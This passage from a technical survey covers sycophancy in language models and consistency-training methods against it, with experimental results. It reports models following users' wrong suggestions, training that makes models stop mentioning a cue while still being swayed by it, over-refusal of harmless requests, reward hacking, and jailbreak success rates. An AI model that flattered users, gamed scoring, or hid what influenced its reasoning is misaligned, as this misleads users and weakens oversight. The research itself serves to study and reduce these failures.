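These methods suit opinions because an opinion names a particular answer, and tone usually doesn't. Zhao and colleagues found that the small effects of emotional openings varied with the task, the model and the emotion, and they did not look for a mechanism. If only the tone changed, the clean and cued log-odds would be nearly equal for most questions, so calculating the normalised logit difference would mean dividing by a number close to zero. We could instead select questions whose answers a given tone reliably flips, check them on fresh samples, and then apply the same patching and label swap.

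*Under Pressure* (2026) examines the internals of two very small models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, after emotionally framed follow-ups. For all seven framings, the difference from a calm version was largest in the last layer. Differences from earlier layers can accumulate there, so this result doesn't show where tone enters the computation. Steering the models along these differences had effects in the expected direction in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

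Findings from short prompts may also not hold later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that makes a model more likely to answer "yes" in simple contexts. For questions about chakras, pushing the model along this direction had opposite effects in an empty context and after a full conversation. A head or direction we identify from single questions might have a different role after twenty exchanges.

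The evidence on large models is also limited. Chen and colleagues studied models with at most 9 billion parameters. Pandey tested models with up to 72 billion, but only by using coarser interventions than in the small models. At 70 billion, suppressing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because other heads could take over. Removing a direction from the whole residual stream still raised Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy by 27 points.

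The largest gap is in models that reason in writing before they answer, because these experiments mostly measure the first token of an immediate answer. In a long solution to Jake's problem, the user's remark might affect one early sentence, for example by making the model overlook the $5. Every later token can attend to that sentence, and the rest of the arithmetic might follow from it without error. By the final answer, the opinion heads could be inactive and the retrieval heads could be fetching what the written reasoning supports, so patching at the last token would not reveal the remark's effect.

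## How does consistency training teach a model to ignore a cue?

Consistency training pairs each clean prompt with a version that contains the cue, and trains the model to respond to the cued prompt as it responds to the clean one. The target comes from the model itself, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The training also doesn't require finding the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. The methods differ in what has to match. In the table, "original" means the model before this training.

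| Method | What has to match | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The text of the response | The original model's response to the clean prompt |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The residual stream | The original model's run on the clean prompt |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | Every head's attention weights | The original model's run on the clean prompt |
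| MLP consistency training (MLPCT) | Activations inside the feed-forward networks | The original model's run on the clean prompt |
| On-policy consistency training (OPCT) | The probability of each token the model writes during training | The original model, given the clean prompt and the same text so far |
| Rate matching (RMCT) | How often the model picks the cued option | The current model's rate on the clean prompt |

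### Copying the clean response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT and applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Jake's problem, it works as follows:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its response y, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)" to the prompt, choosing the option at random.
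3. Train the model to produce y when it reads the cued prompt.

The loss is

L = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | cued prompt, y_<t)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y_t is the token at position t of the saved response, and y_<t is the part of the response before it. If the saved response is just "C" and the model gives C a probability of 0.2 on the cued prompt, the loss is 1.61. When that probability reaches 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

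The random choice in step 2 keeps the remark from carrying any information about the correct answer.

Chua and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 such prompts, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on clean prompts paired with its own responses to them. They measured bias as how often the model picked a particular wrong option with the cue, minus how often it picked that option without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of answers, they counted how often the model changed its answer. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

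| Source of bias | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two answers to compare swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

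About a third of the improvement on the trained cue also appears in the control, so that part does not depend on pairing the prompts. The remaining improvement does depend on pairing, and some of it carries over to other biases. BCT even helped with "Are you sure?", although in Llama and Mistral that challenge works through largely different attention heads from a suggested answer. BCT helped little against arguments, perhaps because the model copies flawed steps from them. It had no effect on bias from the order of answers, and Chua and colleagues point out that swapping two answers adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

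The training prompts contained 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, placed at different points, and this variety helped. Training on the full set reduced bias from the untrained sources to 63% of its original level on average, compared with 80% for a single wording.

### Copying the clean activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They first used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions from MMLU in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced the prompt's activations with those from a run without the suggestion. The model avoided the user's answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% with only layer 20 patched, and 86% with every layer patched. Patching a single layer is not enough because the suggestion can still affect the answer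 through the others. The remaining 14% includes questions that the model gets wrong even without the suggestion. The patching also stopped where the response began, so the model could still attend to the suggestion while writing.

ACT trains the weights to produce the clean activations without any patching:

L = average over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖h_θ(ℓ, t; cued) − h_θ₀(ℓ, t; clean)‖²

Here h is the residual stream and θ₀ is the original weights, which stay fixed. The positions t cover only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. If the user's remark precedes Jake's problem, the shared tokens include the whole question. If the remark comes last, they include only the few formatting tokens that close the user's message, but the vectors at the question's tokens already match.

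The table compares the two methods by how often the model avoids a user's wrong answer and by its accuracy on clean MMLU questions, both in per cent.

| Model | Avoids wrong answer: original | BCT | ACT | Clean accuracy: original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
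| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points, and neither was clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was trained and tested with its reasoning step off, had less room to improve. ACT training did not fully reproduce the patched state in Gemma 2 2B. It brought the model only to 64%, about the same as patching one layer, while patching all the layers reached 86%.

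It matters that the targets come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on clean responses from GPT-3.5, its clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the clean response relative to the response the model gives when cued. DPO was the best method for Gemma 2 2B, with 72.0% avoidance, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic, lowering avoidance from 86.0% to 73.0%.

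The methods differed much more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Here the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the target is that refusal or its activations. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two test sets.

| Training | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 93.8 |
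| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| DPO | 5.8 | 73.8 |
| Responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6 | 85.1 |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. With ACT, the model refused fewer harmless requests but complied with many more harmful ones. Using both gave the same result as BCT alone. Training on the older model's refusals arguably struck a better balance than BCT, so fresh targets did not always help.

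The harmless test requests resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The second column is also imprecise because it is based on only 191 requests. Irpan and colleagues chose each method's settings by a combined safety and helpfulness score, and some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

The researchers had expected ACT to be either impossible to train or much more effective than BCT, since it constrains the computation more directly. ACT could be trained, but at best it did slightly better than BCT, and on jailbreaks it was usually worse. In Gemma 3 4B, neither method achieved the other's goal. BCT moved the clean and cued activations further apart, and ACT hardly lowered BCT's loss. A model can therefore learn to give matching answers while its internal representations become less alike.

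### Matching attention and feed-forward activations

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two targets other than the residual stream. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and switched it off to get the original model's activations on the clean prompt.

MLPCT compares the activations inside each feed-forward network. If u is the clean vector at some token and v the cued one, the loss is

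1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

averaged over layers and shared tokens. This depends only on direction. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 4), it is 0, whereas ACT's squared distance would be 5. The adapter changes only the attention heads, so the model has to keep the feed-forward activations steady by changing what information the heads deliver.

AttCT compares where each head attends. If P is the head's set of attention weights in the clean run, Q the set in the cued run and M their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

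½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Suppose a head at the end of Jake's problem divides its attention between "$5" and "$10". If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in the clean run but 0.2 and 0.8 in the cued run, the loss is 0.19. It would be 0 if the weights were the same in both runs and 0.69 if they had no overlap.

On average across five models, AttCT reduced sycophancy on held-out prompts to 1.9% of its original level, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT. ACT did best on a separate test with MMLU questions, where 3% of the sycophancy remained. These results support internal targets more strongly than Irpan and colleagues' results do, but the two groups used different models and training set-ups.

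Matching internal targets, however, teaches the model nothing about attacks that put words at the start of its own reply. The prompt comes before those words, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without them. BCT trains on the tokens that follow, and it reduced the extra compliance from these attacks to 0%.

Internal targets also failed when the user kept rejecting the model's answers. After many rejections, Gemma 3 27B's replies read as increasingly distressed. Another model scored this distress out of 10, and BCT lowered the average score on mathematical puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54. All three internal methods, however, made highly distressed replies more common. Gautam and colleagues conclude that output training suits problems that develop over the course of a response.

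### Training on the model's own mistakes

A weakness of BCT is that during training the model always continues from text that the original model wrote on the clean prompt, but in use it continues from its own text, which may already contain an error. If the user's remark makes the model overlook the $5 in its first sentence, BCT has given it no practice at continuing from that mistake.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this with OPCT. The model in training, called the student, writes a response to the cued prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and the student's response and gives a probability for every token in it. For each token, the method computes

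δ_t = log p_student(y_t | cued prompt, y_<t) − log p_teacher(y_t | clean prompt, y_<t)

and updates the student to lower the total. Suppose the student writes "B", to which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.05. Then δ is 2.5, and training makes "B" less likely. If the student writes "C" with a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, δ is −1.1, and "C" becomes more likely.

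This could help with long written solutions. The teacher should assign low probability to the student's words where the remark first causes an error. Both models should assign reasonably high probability to later steps that follow correctly from that error, so training should mostly correct the sentence that introduced it.

Han and colleagues tested three models that reason in writing. Before training, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. BCT lowered this to 11.2% and OPCT to 8.1%. BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 32–38% of the time on the three models used for that test before training, at most 4% after BCT and at most 1% after OPCT. OPCT needs more computing power because the student generates new responses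 throughout training. It also can only teach what the teacher already does on the clean prompt.

### Does the model learn to hide the cue?

BCT trains a model on responses to the clean prompt, which cannot mention the user's remark. This makes any sentence about the remark less likely, even a useful one such as "You suggest $20, but that leaves out the $5". The model could then stop mentioning the user's opinion while still following it, and anyone checking its reasoning for that influence would miss it. OPCT creates the same pressure because its teacher is not shown the remark.

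GPT-3.5 seldom mentioned cues even before training. Chua and colleagues read its biased answers and found that, among those that followed a user's suggestion, 4% mentioned the suggestion before training and none did after BCT. Because the starting rate was so low, it is hard to tell whether training makes the model hide a cue's influence.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, studied the problem in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Their alternative, RMCT, trains only on the final choice:

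1. Sample 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the cued one.
2. Find the share of responses that pick the cued option in each case, p_clean and p_cued.
3. Give every response to the cued prompt a reward, with T = 1 if it picks the cued option and T = 0 if it does not.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make responses with higher rewards more likely.

The reward is

r = −(p_cued − p_clean)(T − p_cued)

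Suppose the model picks B in 40% of responses to the cued prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one. A response that picks B gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero. If the model picks B less often on the cued prompt than on the clean one, the signs reverse, so it gains nothing by ruling out the user's suggestion. A response that discusses the user's remark at length gets the same reward as one that ignores it if both make the same choice.

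Imran and colleagues trained both models on prompts that contained an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on very hard questions with six kinds of cue. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the other five cues, the methods did equally well in Llama, but only RMCT significantly reduced their average effect in gpt-oss-20b. BCT made that model significantly more likely to stand by a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

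The test for hidden influence measured the share of responses that mentioned the cue, among questions where adding the cue switched the answer to the cued option. After BCT, this share fell substantially in both models, both for the trained cue and on average across the others. It did not change in a control trained only on clean prompts, so further training alone does not explain the fall. RMCT lowered the share for the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b but caused no significant fall for any untrained cue.

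A lower rate of mentioning the cue does not by itself prove that a model has become more secretive. Imagine 100 switched answers, half of which mention the cue. If training prevents 40 of the switches that mention it and 10 of those that don't, the rate falls from 50% to 20%, although the model has not become less candid in any response. Some switches also happen by chance, because the researchers compared only one sampled response to each prompt, and the model has no reason to mention the cue in those cases. As training removes the cue's real effects, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, which can also lower the rate.

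The comparison with RMCT makes chance a less likely explanation. In Llama, both methods reduced switching on untrained cues by the same amount, but only BCT reduced mentions. The two methods might still have fixed different cases. To settle this, someone could compare responses to the same questions before and after training, using only the questions where repeated samples show that the cue still has an effect.

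RMCT had a significant effect with 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But those 64 questions required 16,384 sampled responses, so RMCT used more computing power overall. Neither method significantly changed accuracy on clean prompts. Imran and colleagues also caution that rewarding only the final choice does not guarantee candid reasoning. If nearly every response that mentions the cue also follows it, training the model not to follow the cue will also discourage it from mentioning the cue.

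RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, although the experiments always used one. It could instead move the rates for several prompts towards their average. This would suit tone, because neither the polite nor the rude version of a question is an obvious standard for the other.

### Pairs of prompts as environments

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, since adding the user's opinion to a prompt should not change the output. This property is counterfactual invariance, with the clean and cued prompts as the two environments. Consistency training can enforce it directly because it has both versions of every question. A model that answered A to every question would also be invariant, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with an ordinary training objective. BCT, ACT and OPCT avoid this trivial solution because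 their targets come from a fixed model that already answers questions. RMCT adds a penalty for moving too far from a fixed model.

IRM looks for features whose relationship to the correct answer is stable. Consistency training instead uses the model's own clean response as the target, without checking whether it is correct. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of clean MMLU questions right, so on questions of similar difficulty about four targets in ten would be wrong. If the model answers B to Jake's problem on its own and a user correctly suggests C, BCT trains it to keep answering B. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compare four of these methods in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* and note that ignoring the cue minimizes every method's objective. Consistency training can also spread faults in the clean behaviour, and Africa and Mani found in the experiments for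 *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that some faults became worse.

Consistency training also has no equivalent of ICP's test for which variables are causes. ACT tries to hold the entire residual stream fixed at the shared tokens, including directions unrelated to the answer. BCT constrains only the response. With either method, a low loss does not show whether the model relies more on its arithmetic or has only learned to ignore phrases like "I believe".

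## What does consistency training change inside the model, and what does it damage?

Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods (BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT) on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt began with a user's suggested answer, followed by the question and its options. The models replied with a letter, without first reasoning in writing. The researchers recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

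The table shows how often, in per cent, a wrong cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the cued one on new questions. "Other cues" is an average over five kinds of cue not used in training, such as a planted earlier answer or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
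| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, and RMCT generalized best to the other cues. In Gemma, much of that advantage comes from a preference for the letter D. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of the clean questions, and a model that favors D follows suggestions of A, B or C less often. After adjusting for this preference, RMCT did about as well as BCT on the other cues in Gemma, but it was still clearly better in Llama.

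BCT had opposite effects on Llama's responses to the other cues, and these cancel out, so it seems to have no effect overall. Llama became less likely to stick to a planted wrong answer (58%, down from 75%) and more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option (74%, up from 51%).

### Good advice loses its influence too

The original evaluations of these methods used only cues that suggested wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues also took questions that a model answered wrongly on the clean prompt both before and after training. They then suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which the model gave the suggested answer, before and after training.

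| Model and training | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong suggestions by about the same amount. This is a hard test of whether the model can favor correct suggestions, though, because it doesn't know the answer and only partial knowledge could lead it to prefer the correct one. Even before training, it followed correct suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones, so training could not have reduced that preference much.

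A more realistic form of selectivity would be to accept suggestions when unsure and resist them when the model knows the answer. Training reduced how often models followed wrong suggestions on questions they got right by themselves, but it also reduced how often they followed correct suggestions on questions they got wrong. Gupta and colleagues would have called the training selective if the drop for correct suggestions had been at most half the drop for wrong ones. In seven of the eight trained models, it was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large. The eighth, Llama after BCT, did worse, with a drop of 15 points for correct suggestions and only 4 for wrong ones. Part of the imbalance arises because the models followed correct suggestions more often before training. Relative to the starting rates, the two drops were about equal in the other seven models.

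This result is unsurprising because ignoring the cue minimizes all four training objectives. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, BCT's target contradicted the suggestion in 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama, which taught the models to reject correct suggestions. The suggestions in the training data were also right only 20% of the time, worse than guessing among four options, so nothing in the data would teach a model to trust a user.

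Larger models that reason in writing can have the same problem. In an experiment cited by Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's. The models became less likely to agree with users who suggested the correct answer.

### What would teach a model to be selective?

An obvious remedy is to choose targets that depend on whether the suggestion is right. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT that do this. Gold-gated BCT uses the answer key to pick the model's clean answer as the target if it is correct, or the suggestion if only the suggestion is correct. It drops the question if both are wrong. Bayes-BCT needs no answer key because it uses Bayes' rule to shift the model's clean probabilities towards the suggestion, as if users were right 80% of the time, and samples a target from the result.

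Neither gold-gated nor Bayesian targets made BCT reduce only the following of wrong suggestions. Ordinary BCT lowered the rate at which Gemma followed wrong suggestions by 30 points and the rate for correct ones by 38. The drops were 23 and 24 points with gold-gated targets, and 19 and 28 with Bayesian targets, so both versions mostly just weakened the training. In Llama, neither version clearly lowered the rate for wrong suggestions.

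The prompts may be part of the problem. Right and wrong suggestions came from the same set of templates, so a model could tell them apart only by what it already knew about the question. To learn to tell them apart in other ways, it would need prompts that show how well supported a suggestion is, for example by giving the source's track record or a piece of evidence. It would also need many cases in which it is wrong and the suggestion is right, and a training signal that rewards the correct answer.

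Some evidence suggests that such changes help. Gupta and colleagues cite *Making bias non-predictive* (2026), in which the cue was right half of the time and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. The trained models still performed well when the cue was right. The training method matters as well as the data. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) taught models when to accept persuasion by training them to prefer some responses over others, but in a benchmark by Yang and Yeung (2026), ordinary supervised training on the same targets did not have this effect.

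Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models on prompts that show the difference. After the model answers, the user either names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" or gives a reference note supporting the correct answer. A good model keeps its correct answers in the first case and corrects its wrong ones in the second. The researchers used DPO, the preference method described earlier, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets.

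Training only on the first case made the models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the models also became less likely to correct themselves when given a note, at least when it was presented as the user's own claim. Some of these losses were small. The largest was in Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking questions, where giving in fell by 33 points and correction by 54. Training on both cases together improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations, so a visible difference helps but is not enough. Three of the other seven combinations involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in to begin with.

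Ma and colleagues suggest that giving in and updating are hard to separate because they use the same parts of the model. On one question set, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most important for giving in were also among the 50 most important for updating. But both lists come from similar questions and the same pair of answer scores, so they would share any neuron that helps answer such questions in general. The weight-removal experiment by Shapira and colleagues is stronger evidence, because removing weights chosen only for sycophancy also weakened good corrections.

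### The position of the cue matters

Gupta and colleagues moved the suggestion to three other places in the prompt. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced Llama's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A negative number means that the model followed them more often after training.

| Training | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
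|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Gemma showed the same pattern for BCT, ACT and AttCT, though BCT still removed 40% of suggestion-following when the suggestion came just after the options. Late suggestions are stronger to begin with, but this doesn't explain the drop in effectiveness. Among combinations of wording and position that had similar effects on the original Llama, ACT removed 82% of suggestion-following when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

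Token order is a likely explanation. A suggestion can change the vectors at the options only if it comes before them, so training with early suggestions may have blocked its influence on those vectors without blocking its influence through later tokens.

RMCT in Llama is the clear exception. It differs from the other methods in rewarding only the final choice and in adapting more of the network, but the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. RMCT in Gemma also appears to still work after the options, but this again comes mostly from its preference for D. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, it removed only 18% just after the options and 10% at the end.

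Some of this weakness comes from the training data. Unlike Chua and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues put every training cue at the start of the prompt, to suit ACT's loss. When they spread BCT's training cues over all four positions, the reduction for suggestions at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% in Gemma and reached 55% in Llama. But the reduction for suggestions at the start fell from 72% to 38% in Llama. Correct suggestions still lost more influence than wrong ones in both models.

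### The same heads carry the remaining errors

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin identified a few attention heads through which cues influence the answer. Reader heads attend from the last token, where the answer begins, to the letter that the cue names. Writer heads attend mainly to other tokens, but restoring their output from a run without the cue corrects many of the answers that the cue changed. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching the top eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the errors from four kinds of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

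These heads already exist before a model learns to act as an assistant. When the researchers copied the earlier model's query and output weights for these heads into the finished assistant, it followed cues about as often as before. But the copied heads still received input from the assistant's other layers, so the experiment shows only that later training did not put the behaviour into these weights. It is also uncertain whether readers pass the cue to writers. The researchers tested that path only in Gemma-2-2B, where the writers also passed on the effects of random heads.

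The circuit is still useful for examining the errors that remain after consistency training. Gupta and colleagues patched seven of these heads in Gemma and three in Llama at the last token. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. In the original models, it corrected 82% of cue-caused errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

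The result was similar for the trained cue in Gemma, where patching corrected 88% to 97% of the remaining errors, so the training did not remove the circuit. Most of the remaining errors overall came from cues that the training did not include, and those might be expected to use the old route anyway. Patching the remaining errors can't show how the training prevented the others.

To find that out, the researchers used a layer swap:

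1. Divide the model's layers into four blocks: two before the circuit, one that contains it and one after it.
2. Copy the trained model's attention weights for one block into the original model.
3. Take questions where the original model gave in to the cue, and compare how many the hybrid and the trained model each resist.

The table gives the hybrid's successes as a percentage of the trained model's. The rows add up to more than 100% because two blocks can each prevent the same error on their own.

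| Model and training | First block | Second block | Circuit | After the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BCT | 71 | 72 | 28 | 25 |
| Llama, ACT | 73 | 70 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama, AttCT | 72 | 70 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemma, BCT | 49 | 71 | 29 | 3 |
| Gemma, ACT | 49 | 51 | 38 | 2 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 60 | 60 | 18 | 0 |

Most of the useful changes occur before the circuit. ACT and AttCT probably reduce the signal that reaches the reader heads. In Gemma, these heads attended to the trained cue about a fifth less than before on questions where the training prevented an error, but at most 2% less on questions where the cue still worked. This is only a correlation, and across all the questions attention fell by 11% to 14%, less than the predicted 30%. The swap can't test RMCT, which also changes weights outside the attention heads.

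If consistency training weakens a signal that correct and wrong cues share, both kinds of cue should lose influence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tests this in Gemma by reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions added and 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added.

Other training can strengthen the signal. The same paper reports that a final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons in two other model families. Swapping attention patterns in the six layers just below the readers moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. Even 125 steps of training on harmless instructions made the consistency-trained models more likely to give in. This training raised the rate for the RMCT-trained Llama from 4% to 19%. But the original Llama's rate also rose, from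 56% to 70%, so it isn't clear that consistency training is especially fragile.

### Do the methods learn different solutions?

Gautam and colleagues concluded that BCT works differently from the methods with internal targets. They compared Gemma-3-4B before and after training on 300 questions that included a user's suggestion, and measured the average direction in which each method moved the activations. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT moved them in similar directions. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and tended to be opposite deeper in the network. Training with one internal target also lowered the losses for the other internal targets, but BCT did not.

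These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, because two methods can move activations in different directions and still weaken the same signal before it reaches the reader heads. Gautam and colleagues also found that blocking the shift in the residual stream at any one of the middle layers removed nearly all of the shift's effect on answers, for BCT as well as for the other methods. In Llama, the layer swap is some evidence of a difference between BCT and the other methods, since a quarter of BCT's effect could come from layers after the circuit.

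The methods' shared weaknesses don't prove that they work the same way inside the model either. All four objectives reward ignoring the cue, and all four methods used training prompts with the cue at the front. Those two facts alone could explain the loss of good advice and the dependence on position. The evidence from patching and layer swaps is more specific, but it comes from two fairly small models, with only one training run per method for Llama.

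### When the clean answer is the problem

Besides making a model ignore useful cues, consistency training can strengthen a fault already present in the model's clean behaviour. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters into 108 versions, each with one of four known faults, and applied seven consistency methods. These included ACT, BCT, training on the best-scoring of several sampled answers, and asking the model to improve its own draft.

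The table gives the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which it became less common.

| Fault | ACT | BCT | Runs that improved, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples) | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
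| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which vary from one response to the next, and reinforces coherent ones. Their sycophantic models, which had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while their reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. Training answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it measures agreement between two models rather than how stable one model's behaviour is.

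Africa and Mani also tested whether the methods cause harm by selecting bad answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common only if high-scoring answers tend to have that fault. In one test, the share of answers with reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across the scores, and training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among several. They therefore attribute most of the effect to the shift from the model's usual outputs to the answers used as training labels. Sycophancy seems to be different, because training on one unselected answer per prompt left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while training on self-improved drafts raised it by 7.8 points.

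Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with their own results to their starting models, which were already sycophantic, often even in the clean responses used as targets. This explanation is incomplete. A clean prompt such as "find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21" contains no opinion to agree with, though the model might still respond with praise. The damage also occurred mostly in models without instruction tuning. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

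A training target that helps with one problem can also make another worse. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to reduce Gemma 3 27B's distress at repeated rejection, harmful requests in a jailbreak test succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should have refused.

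## Can the objectives of invariant learning be used on today's language models?

Consistency training can spread a fault in the clean response because it treats that response as correct. Invariant learning compares several environments without assuming that any one is correct. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) rarely beat ordinary training on images, but several groups have adapted its basic idea to language models. Some compare the rewards for responses across environments, and others compare weight updates or remove surface details from the text.

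### Pairs of prompts with no correct version

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated gender (female or male) or race (black or white), so neither prompt in a pair is the clean version. A language model labelled each pair by whether this detail should affect the answer, following a policy developed with domain experts. Under these labels, the detail should not matter in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, but should matter in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either kind of answer is acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that people could contest these labels.

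They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person, then trained it with GRPO. This reinforcement learning method samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

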